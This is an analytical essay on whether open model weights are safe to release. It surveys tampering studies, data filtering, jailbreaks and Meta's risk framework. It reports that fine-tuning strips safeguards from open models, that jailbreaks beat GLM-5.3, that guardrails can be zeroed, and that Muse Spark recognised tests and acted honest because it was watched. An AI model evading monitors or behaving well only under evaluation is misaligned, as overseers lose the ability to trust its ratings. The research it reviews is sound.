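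OpenAI's main reassurance about gpt-oss was that it did not add much to what people could already get. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) highlights a less reassuring result from OpenAI's tests. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models came within five points of human experts. On another test, which involved finding errors in laboratory procedures, the models still fell well short of experts.

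This kind of test is much better than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests, and it doesn't require a theory about what language models can never do. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But OpenAI still justified the release by the model's weakness, which it measured rather than assumed. If the altered gpt-oss had reached the High level, the result would have been a reason to keep the weights private, and OpenAI would still have had no safe way to publish them.

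OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology only a month earlier. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued, and wrote that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods. They also warned against comparing each model only with those already public, because a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous level.

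### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer might instead try to publish a model that is strong in general but lacks knowledge of a few dangerous subjects. An attacker would then have to teach the model those subjects. Refusals only stop a model from using knowledge it already has, and tampering can make that knowledge available again.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. A program searched the training text for terms connected with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document with several such terms, about 8% of the total. In another, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training,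 and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

The filtered models still did poorly after further training meant to teach them the missing biology. This training used 300 million tokens of relevant text and ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. That is more than ten times as much training as the best earlier methods had withstood.

However, when O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage about as well as an ordinary model could. Someone who connects the model to a library of scientific papers may therefore supply much of the knowledge that filtering left out. The researchers added circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous topics. This stopped the model from using the passages, but every combination of defences failed when the attackers both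 retrained the model and gave it the passages.

Ten thousand steps is also not very many. The researchers' own attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful processors. They thought good training material might be a bigger obstacle, since the research collection they used, together with its tests, had cost its makers more than $200,000. But only one attacker has to pay for this, because anyone who succeeds can publish the retrained model for everyone else.

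The experiment also used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology, and models much weaker than the leading ones. Filtering seemed less effective in a larger model, gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in its training material by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that it still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that cut. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn a good deal from the half that remains, but they suggest that filtering has to be thorough to work.

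In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a more precise way to filter training data. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge in the filtered model as in a model made to forget it after training by a leading method.

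The benefit grew with the size of the model, which is a good sign for larger ones. But Llama 3.1 405B is more than 200 times as large as the largest model in the experiment, and bigger models relearned the subject with a smaller share of their original training. Many users want medical knowledge, so the experiment also illustrates how filtering can remove something useful. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that developers who filter must either leave some dangerous text in or throw useful text out. It proposes steering unwanted knowledge into one part of the model during training and then deleting that part. Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown such methods to work only on a small scale.

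*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that developers with enough computing power get the best models by not filtering their data at all. The experiments dealt with low-quality text, not dangerous text, but a company competing to build the best model may be reluctant to throw away any useful data.

Filtering is least promising for hacking, where the evidence of danger from language models is strongest. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate knowledge used for attack from knowledge used for defence in this field. A programmer has to understand a security hole to fix it, so a model with no information about such holes would be of little use to the defenders LeCun hopes to help.

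### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers leave the training data alone and try to make the finished model harder to alter. Some simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to keep its safeguards. Developers of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other people attacked the models, even the best methods failed within several hundred training steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

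This record is also a reason for caution about filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models, and a determined outsider might need fewer than 10,000 steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well protections for open-weight models work in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that some models might allow acute misuse if developers published their weights, even with safeguards.

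### Releasing in stages

A developer can also give people access gradually and publish the weights last. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by a company that develops open models, recommends staged release because publication is irreversible, and it also recommends support for defenders. In a staged release, users get some of the benefits while the developer watches how they use the model. In the worked example, if this reduces the share of the benefit that testing uses up from a fifth to a tenth, testing is worth about 8.0 instead of 7.0.

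Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model that wrote the attacks on Firefox, in stages in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners examined the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The stages gave some defenders a head start, but they did not keep the ability to write such attacks out of the published weights. Z.ai may have judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, but it can't recall the weights if it changes its mind.

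Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. If a model moves into the red zone after its release, Tse and colleagues can only recommend that the rest of society prepare for it.

### Closed models leak too

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models aren't safe either. LLaMA was available only to approved researchers when it leaked, and Meta couldn't recall the weights. The developer of a closed model couldn't recall its weights either if someone stole and published them. Users also find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Rathi and Radford write that jailbreaks that take few resources to find can defeat even the filters companies run alongside their closed models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise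 says that heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can also override a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's service, which some companies allow.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They assumed that a determined attacker could get roughly the same help from the public o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful question into innocent ones.

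A fair comparison between open and closed models includes the risk that closed weights are stolen, but that risk is still smaller than the certainty of publication. In the worked example, a dangerous closed model did 50 units of harm before the company withdrew it. If there is also a 10% chance that somebody steals and publishes the weights, causing the full 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from a dangerous model is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 145. The break-even chance that the model is dangerous then falls from 20% to about 7%. If the chance of theft is 50%, it falls to about 2%, only slightly above the 1% for open weights, so a company with poor security gains little by keeping a model closed.

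The ability to withdraw a model helps most against attackers who need to use it for a long time. Someone who jailbreaks a model to run hacking agents against hundreds of companies has to keep using it for weeks, and the developer can fix the weakness and close the account in the meantime. But an attacker who needs only a single piece of information may get it before the developer notices, and blocking the jailbreak the next day does no good.

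## Arguments for open weights that do not assume weak models

Nobody can recall published weights, so the best arguments for publishing them would still hold if a model turned out to be much more capable than its developer expected. Supporters of open weights make several arguments that might meet this standard, some about how much danger a release adds and others about what the world loses when a few companies keep the best models to themselves.

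### What a release adds to existing risks

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm people already do without open models.
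3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Scam emails, for example, are much older than language models, and existing filters can catch machine-written ones too. A critic of open weights therefore has to show that open models write scams that get past the filters, or write so many that the defences fail.

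Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding security flaws in software, because attackers already had programs that did this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and others can then use the result with much less skill than Photoshop requires. Many of these generators run on a phone. An image generator can't plan or reason, so the method can reveal serious danger in a model that LeCun would consider very limited. It can also show that a very capable model adds little risk, if people could already do everything the model helps with.

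The low rating for software depended on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Now that GLM-5.3 can write working attacks on Firefox, somebody would have to repeat the assessment before relying on it.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six of them incomplete. One was a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who accepted that open release had been good for most software but argued that some highly capable models expected soon might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. A lack of evidence that Llama 2 is dangerous also does little to refute a prediction about its successors.

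Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps don't settle whether to release a model. The steps don't weigh the risks against the benefits, and they can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The paper also leaves out the possibility of an AI takeover, so it doesn't help someone whose main worry is loss of control.

### Official positions since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, took the same approach in a report to President Biden, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Under the report's definition, a risk is marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed weights. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines. And future models must add to the risk from weights that are already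 public. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence and stay ready to act.

This advice depended partly on the models of 2024 being weak. NTIA wrote that no existing model gave people more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did, but that future models might. It also recognised that evidence of danger might appear only after a model's release. It suggested watching the leading closed models for early warning, since open ones would probably match them within months or years. This is useful, but a lag of only a few months would leave little time to act.

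Later official statements are more guarded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. This favourable verdict depends on the models being weak. Tse and colleagues cite it in their framework for the most capable open models but leave out that condition.

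The American government has not settled on a position. In August, Wright (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's Answer to Growing AI Safety Concerns* that a draft White House framework for testing unreleased models exempted open ones. That same month, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

### When a strong open model is already public

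The argument about marginal risk is most persuasive when an equally dangerous model is already available. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, found that Z.ai's model could build complete attacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and so has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it. If Meta now published a model that was equally good at hacking, criminals would gain little, however intelligent the model was.

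This argument covers only the abilities the two models share. GLM-5.3's skill at hacking is no reason to publish a model that is better at biology. The Chinese model's availability also reduces the benefits of release, because researchers and small companies can already download it. This is why NTIA applied its three conditions to benefits as well as risks. Meta would then need a reason for people to prefer its model to the Chinese one. Zuckerberg offers one when he says he wants the leading AI systems to reflect American and democratic values.

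Small increases in risk can also add up when each developer compares its model only with the last release. Suppose each new open model is 10% more useful to attackers than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that it is adding little, but after ten releases the best open model is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as useful to attackers as when they started. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect, and NTIA wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

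Developers could avoid the problem by comparing every model with what people were able to do on some fixed date. But a company that releases second would then be held responsible for a danger somebody else created, and if it held back, it would give up the benefits of release without preventing much harm. A fixed baseline makes more sense as a rule for the whole industry than for one company, and Chinese developers would need to agree to it. They may be less indifferent to safety than this argument for release assumes. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai that had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

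### Balance of power

LeCun's "good AI against your bad AI" argument is that a strong open model will help attackers but will help defenders more. Zuckerberg gave a reason to expect this in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). A year later he sounded less sure, and said that real superintelligence would bring "a whole different set of safety concerns".

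By August 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing that safety rests on distributing superintelligence widely. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he says that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

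The comparison with a court is a little too optimistic. A court has a judge, and both sides know that there is a case, whereas a hacker chooses when to attack and the victim may not notice. The companies that Claude broke into did not notice. Whether equal tools favour the defender depends on the kind of attack.

**Software.** Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and one search with a good model has a 90% chance of finding each of them. The developer searches once and fixes what it finds. An attacker then searches once with the same model. If the searches are independent, there is a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance that the developer misses a given flaw and the attacker finds it. The attacker needs only one usable flaw and finds nine on average.

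Now suppose the developer has more computing power and searches three times. Its probability of missing each flaw is then 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that the attacker finds at least one usable flaw falls to 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 9%. Zuckerberg has this situation in mind, and a better model further strengthens the developer's position. He expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

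The calculation assumes that the developer searches first and that everyone installs the fixes at once. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the delay between when a fix was published and when it reached users' computers. A hospital that runs ten-year-old software may never get a fix.

For the transition, Zuckerberg proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can secure critical systems early. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by first offering Claude Mythos Preview only to those it trusted, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model.

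Both plans help defenders by giving them something attackers don't have yet. Zuckerberg also says that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models than attackers, which can be true only if someone keeps those models private for a while. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the most dangerous course is for leading labs to keep powerful models for themselves, unless the head start is short and many defenders share it.

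A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to a million computers, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, and then people have to agree to take it. More computing power may speed up the vaccine's design, but it helps much less with the later steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

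Zuckerberg treats biology separately and recommends humility, because there are few precedents. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because hacking is more lucrative. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve new treatments faster. Controls on materials are a good idea and would work however capable the model was. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request.

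He also says that if harmful examples begin to appear, society should adjust its strategy. That would be too late for open weights, because the model used in the first attack would still be available for a second, and in biology the first attack might be a pandemic.

### Self-improving AI and the essay's critics

Zuckerberg himself describes a case in which the balance of power could fail. An AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. With a share *s* of the world's computing power, it would outweigh all other systems combined if 100*s* > 1 − *s*, which requires a share of only about 1%. Publishing its weights would let others catch up if they had enough computers to run it, but would also let them start the same process of self-improvement. Zuckerberg hopes instead that several laboratories will reach this stage at about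 the same time and that people will direct most of the world's computing power towards their own goals, neither of which depends on open weights.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found the essay unconvincing. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that he pointed to the recent break-ins and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. The question is fair, because AI systems can keep each other in check on people's behalf only if enough of them do what people want. Zuckerberg answers that billions of people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so wide adoption would show that developers had solved the problem. But people trust plenty of software that usually works well and still fails badly in unusual circumstances.

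Zuckerberg expects people with competing interests to restrain each other, which can work even if many of them are selfish. Wright's summary, that Zuckerberg trusts people to do the right thing, isn't quite accurate. For mutual restraint to work, it has to come before the damage, and in biology it may not.

### Outside scrutiny

Researchers need a model's weights to study how it arrives at an answer internally. They can also keep using a downloaded model unchanged. Companies regularly retire closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that this makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Much of the evidence about the dangers of open weights comes from open models. Hossain and colleagues could tamper with 21 models only because the developers had released the weights.

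This reason for openness becomes stronger as models become more capable, since finding their faults matters more. LeCun goes further and argues that open AI is safer, as open-source software has historically been. The comparison is only partly right, because programmers can read source code and submit a fix for a faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights in this way. If a researcher finds a dangerous fault, the developer can't make people switch to a repaired version.

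Developers usually don't release the training data either, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model did well on a test because it had already seen the questions. Wright quotes Gary Marcus, who described open weights as "open source with all the good press but far fewer advantages". Attackers can also examine the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

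A more serious objection is that researchers can study a dangerous model without everybody having it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) argues that many benefits of openness are available through other kinds of access, or from smaller, less capable open models. It recommends that developers publish weights only after a period of restricted access in which no substantial harm has emerged.

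Supporters of open weights can point out that a company that chooses who may examine its model can leave out its harshest critics. Studying only small models can also mislead researchers. For example, data filtering seemed less effective in gpt-oss than in a much smaller model. And restricted weights can leak, as LLaMA's did.

These replies are a good case for letting many independent researchers work with a model's weights, preferably researchers chosen by someone other than the developer, but a weaker case for giving the weights to the public. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a few hundred capable researchers would probably find most of what thousands would, without the same risk of misuse.

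### Who controls AI

LeCun's main reason for openness has long been political. According to Digital Watch, he told Nicholas Thompson in 2025 that people need a wide choice of AI assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Only the developer of a closed model can decide what it may say, whereas people who disagree with an open model's rules can change them. Some people who worry about misuse also take this argument seriously. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Elizabeth Seger considers preventing an extreme concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

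The argument that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI depends on AI being powerful. Few people would mind a monopoly on programs that are, in Clegg's words, "quite stupid". The more that work, news and government rely on AI, the more dangerous it is for a few companies to control it.

Open weights spread some kinds of power better than others. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, an expense that anyone who downloads them avoids. But a strong model still needs powerful computers, and the researchers doubt that open weights do much to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. Zuckerberg plans for Meta to serve billions of people, with an auction to set the price for those who want more computing power. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the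 Future agreed with him that open AI is important, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones.

Companies on the other side have commercial interests as well. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, organised an open letter against restricting them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign, and Masnick accuses it of opposing a ban while wanting to forbid everything that makes open models good.

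LeCun expects two or three models to dominate, one or two of them open, much as a few operating systems came to dominate computing. He suggests that countries train the open ones together, each contributing computing power and its own data without handing the data over. Local developers could then adapt the models to their own language and culture. This would give people a real choice of opinions and values, but the products would be built on only a few base models. Tse and colleagues warn that products with the same base model can also share its flaws and fail together. For example, a Hindi assistant and a Portuguese one could express different political views but have the same security flaw.

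Released weights can't be recalled, which is an advantage for a country that relies on AI. A foreign company can refuse to serve the country, as OpenAI refused developers in China, but nobody can switch off a model that its hospitals and ministries have already downloaded. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, makes a similar case for activists who oppose authoritarian governments. But those governments can download the same weights, as Chinese military researchers did to build ChatBIT, and their secret police can then keep their questions as private as activists can.

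The political argument is strong even if models are highly capable. But the danger of misuse also grows with capability, so a supporter of release has to show that concentrated control would be worse. A compromise is possible at least for national independence, because a country only needs a model good enough to run its services, and one a year behind the best may do.

### Opening the systems that LeCun wants to build

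LeCun hopes to replace language models with systems that can plan and understand the physical world, and he wants these to be open too. Language models were supposed to be safe because they lack these abilities. A system that could predict how a cell culture will respond might help a beginner do the laboratory work that most people in the 2025 trial failed to complete. If LeCun is right about language models, his own research may be more likely than they are to lead to dangerous AI, and the limitation thesis gives no reason to publish the results of that research.

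His reason for confidence is a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system combines a world model with objectives, which score the predicted results. The world model doesn't try to predict every detail, such as the texture of a carpet, but works with a more abstract description of the situation. The system searches for the best-scoring series of actions before it does anything. In simplified form, if *s*₀ is the present state of the world and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are actions, the world model *f* predicts

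*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *a*₁), *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *a*₂), …

and the system chooses the actions with the lowest total cost,

*T* + λ*G*.

*T* measures how far the predicted result falls short of the user's request. *G* is the guardrail, which adds a large penalty for every predicted state in which someone might get hurt, and λ sets how much the guardrail counts.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a pan of hot oil to the table. The short route passes close to a child, so *T* is 10 and *G* is 1,000. The long route is slower but safe, so *T* is 14 and *G* is 0. If λ is 1, the costs are 1,010 and 14, and the robot takes the long route.

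LeCun's system would check every plan against the guardrail whatever the user said, which is an advantage over a language model's trained refusals, since a clever prompt can sometimes get around those. But the system would still have to foresee the harm, and somebody would have to write guardrails for every serious danger, which LeCun admits is an unsolved problem.

Open weights create another problem even if he solves that one. Someone who has the whole system can set λ to 0. The robot's costs are then 10 and 14, so it takes the short route past the child. The same person can also replace *T* with a harmful goal, and the system will use its world model to reach that goal just as efficiently. This might be easier than removing a language model's refusals, because the objectives are a separate part of the system.

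Zuckerberg's idea of alignment has the same weakness. He wants agents to pursue their user's goals within legal and safety boundaries, but a user with the weights can remove those boundaries and still have an agent that pursues their goals.

One possible reply is that developers could build the guardrail into the world model, so that removing the guardrail would ruin the system. Nobody has shown that this would work, and similar protections for language models have usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. When LeCun compared the safety of future AI with that of airliners, Thompson objected that governments regulate aviation closely but barely regulate AI.

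The comparison also assumes that someone can inspect the finished product. A regulator can ground an airline that removes its safety equipment, and might be able to do something similar with robots, since somebody has to make and sell them, but it can't do this with a program on a stranger's computer. LeCun would then have to fall back on the argument that good AI will defeat bad AI, which is more plausible for software than for biology.

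### What each argument needs

None of these arguments depends on language models being limited, but each justifies publishing a highly capable model only if something else is true.

| Argument | Does it need the limitation thesis? | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| The release adds little risk | No | Evidence that people can already get the same help elsewhere, and a baseline that doesn't rise with every release |
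| Strong Chinese models are public anyway | No | A public model that is as good at the dangerous tasks, and some benefit that it doesn't already provide |
| Defenders gain more than attackers from software skills | No | Defenders who search first, fix flaws quickly and get the fixes to users |
| Defenders gain more than attackers from biological skills | No, though weak models would make it less urgent | Effective controls on materials, and treatments that arrive in time |
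| Outsiders can find a model's faults | No | A reason why vetted researchers are not enough, and a way to get repairs to users |
| A few companies should not control AI | No, and it is stronger if models are powerful | Computing power outside those companies, and more danger from concentration than from misuse |
| Countries need AI that nobody can switch off | No | An open model that is good enough, though not necessarily the best |
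| LeCun's future systems will be safe by design | No, since it assumes very capable systems | Guardrails that people with the weights can't remove, or good defences against those who do |

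## How Meta decides which weights to release now

Clegg and LeCun made claims about language models in general, but since 2025 Meta has had a written procedure for judging its most advanced models one at a time. Wang is now mainly responsible for applying it. Meta no longer publishes the weights of every model it finishes. In 2026 it kept its best models private and published the weights of weaker ones.

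### The 2025 framework and Zuckerberg's letter

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025, two months before Llama 4. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would release a "moderate" model, withhold a "high" one, and stop developing a "critical" one. These rules were more definite than the condition Zuckerberg had given Patel a year earlier.

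The framework set a high bar, however. Its main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model with an equally good rival would hardly do. The framework also covered only models more advanced than any in existence, so a model that merely matched OpenAI's best fell outside it, even if both were dangerous.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence. The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* quotes him as saying that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. He didn't list dangerous abilities, but he urged caution because the models were becoming strong. Two years earlier, Clegg had defended Llama 2 by calling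 such models stupid.

### What version 2 covers

Meta rewrote the framework in April 2026, the same week it launched Muse Spark, the first model in the family that succeeded Llama. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as broader and more rigorous. The framework, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the two older risk areas and lists the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent in each.

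Three of the possible catastrophes involve computers. One is a cheap attack that gets past ordinary security and causes mass casualties or great financial loss. Another is AI automatically finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that human experts would need a month or more to find. The third is fraud on an enormous scale, with AI choosing the victims, writing to them and moving the money. The senators' 2023 letter dealt largely with fraud, which Meta now treats as a possible catastrophe if the scale is large enough.

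Meta considers how a model could help three kinds of people make biological or chemical weapons. People with little or moderate skill might make known weapons of medium impact, skilled groups might make the worst known weapons, and groups with extensive resources might develop new ones. Meta leaves nuclear weapons to later research because it thinks the main obstacle is getting the materials, not the information. LeCun had made much the same argument about biological weapons.

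For loss of control, Meta looks for failures of two safeguards rather than trying to list possible catastrophes. The safeguards are people's ability to judge a model before deployment and their ability to monitor it in use, and most loss-of-control catastrophes would have to get past them. The first could fail if a model behaved well only in tests, and the second if a model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

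Meta considers loss of control about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company. A model may try to evade its monitors about equally often in each case. But once Meta has published the weights, it has no monitors on other people's copies, so monitoring depends on whoever runs them.

A catastrophe has to meet four criteria to count under the framework:

- **Plausible:** Meta can describe a chain of causes that leads to it and simulate at least one version in a test.
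- **Catastrophic:** its effects would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring it about today, on that scale or at that cost, with existing tools other than general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once or would have no feasible way to stop them.

### The three levels

The names of the levels have stayed the same, but their consequences have changed.

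| Level | When a model reaches it | Rule in 2025 | Rule from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes | Release | Deploy |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to one | Do not release | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and no safeguard would prevent this | Stop | Continue only with safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level |

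Version 2 is stricter about ratings. A model only has to be a material factor to "substantially contribute", so it can be rated high even when other tools would also have helped. The framework now also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing ones. But version 2 is more lenient about the consequences of a rating, since no level now rules out release altogether.

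The change makes sense for a closed model, which Meta can filter, monitor and withdraw, but less sense for open weights.

Wang and the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, assign the level and approve the deployment. Wang also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so he has an interest in a low rating. Meta provides some checks, including board oversight and protection for employees who report violations, and it promises to publish a report on each major model. It does not need anyone outside the company to agree before it releases the weights.

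### The tests

Meta tests for hacking in two stages. In the first, the model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple puzzles, which require it to break into one poorly defended machine or find a hidden piece of text. If it scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates it moderate or lower for attacks of this kind and skips the second stage.

This is a fairly sensitive screen. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving a puzzle on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, it reaches 75% when

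1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75,

which gives *p* ≈ 13%. A model that fails seven times out of eight can therefore reach the threshold. Ten attempts are also realistic, because a criminal can run a program again at little cost. A model that reliably solves three-quarters of the puzzles and never solves the others gets the same score, so the number alone doesn't show how dependable the model is.

A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta won't deploy it before running harder tests. The model keeps that rating if, for example, it takes over a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, or writes a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

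The condition about alarms is meant to exclude clumsy attacks that real defenders would stop. It may exclude too much, since neither of the victims Anthropic reached after its models' break-ins had noticed anything. The example about software is more demanding of the developer. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox seem to meet it, so if Meta had built GLM-5.3, it would probably have had to rate the model high under its own framework.

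In biology, Meta compares a model's answers with those of experts and measures how often it refuses dangerous questions. One requirement Meta gives as an example is that a model rated high must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, which ask about information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The threshold drops to 40% when testers use common techniques to get around the refusals.

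These are low minimums. At 40%, an attacker gets an unsafe answer 60% of the time. If each new wording had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three wordings would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). The true figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a question once is likely to refuse similar wordings. Meta says it may raise the minimums for more dangerous models. It can evidently do better, since Fortune (2026) reported a 98% refusal rate for Muse Spark on one bioweapons benchmark.

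For loss of control, Meta first checks whether a model can do software work that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can pursue a second task alongside the one it was given. If it can do either, Meta runs harder tests of whether it would deceive its monitors. The example criteria are again lenient, requiring only 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and allowing up to 50% on a test of whether agents turn against the people they work for.

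Good scores on such tests may also be less reassuring than they seem. Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark shortly before its launch, found that the model recognised tests more often than any other Apollo had examined. It often reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated. Meta's framework lists such behaviour as a route to loss of control. This behaviour is also a reason to doubt any rating that depends on how a model behaves rather than what it is able to do. A failed attempt to break into a network is more convincing evidence that a model lacks that ability, unless it failed on purpose.

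### Publishing the weights of a "high" model

Version 2 allows Meta to deploy a model it rates high-risk if the safeguards are sufficient. Meta judges a closed model's safeguards against people who can only send it prompts. Before publishing weights, it also considers people who can train the model further. Meta trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss.

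Suppose a model is capable enough in biology to be rated high risk. In Meta's tests it refuses 90% of dangerous questions, and 60% when the testers try to get around its refusals. These rates are above the example minimums of 80% and 40%, so Meta could offer the model as a closed service. Now suppose an attacker who has the weights retrains the model in an afternoon, and it then refuses only 2%. The safeguards fail against that attacker, so the risk is still high and Meta can't publish the weights.

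The numbers are invented, but the drop is realistic, because Hossain and colleagues removed the safeguards from all 21 open models they tested. Until somebody finds safeguards that survive retraining, "deploy with mitigations" amounts to "do not release" for the weights of a model rated high risk. If Meta applies its own test honestly, its rule has changed only for closed models.

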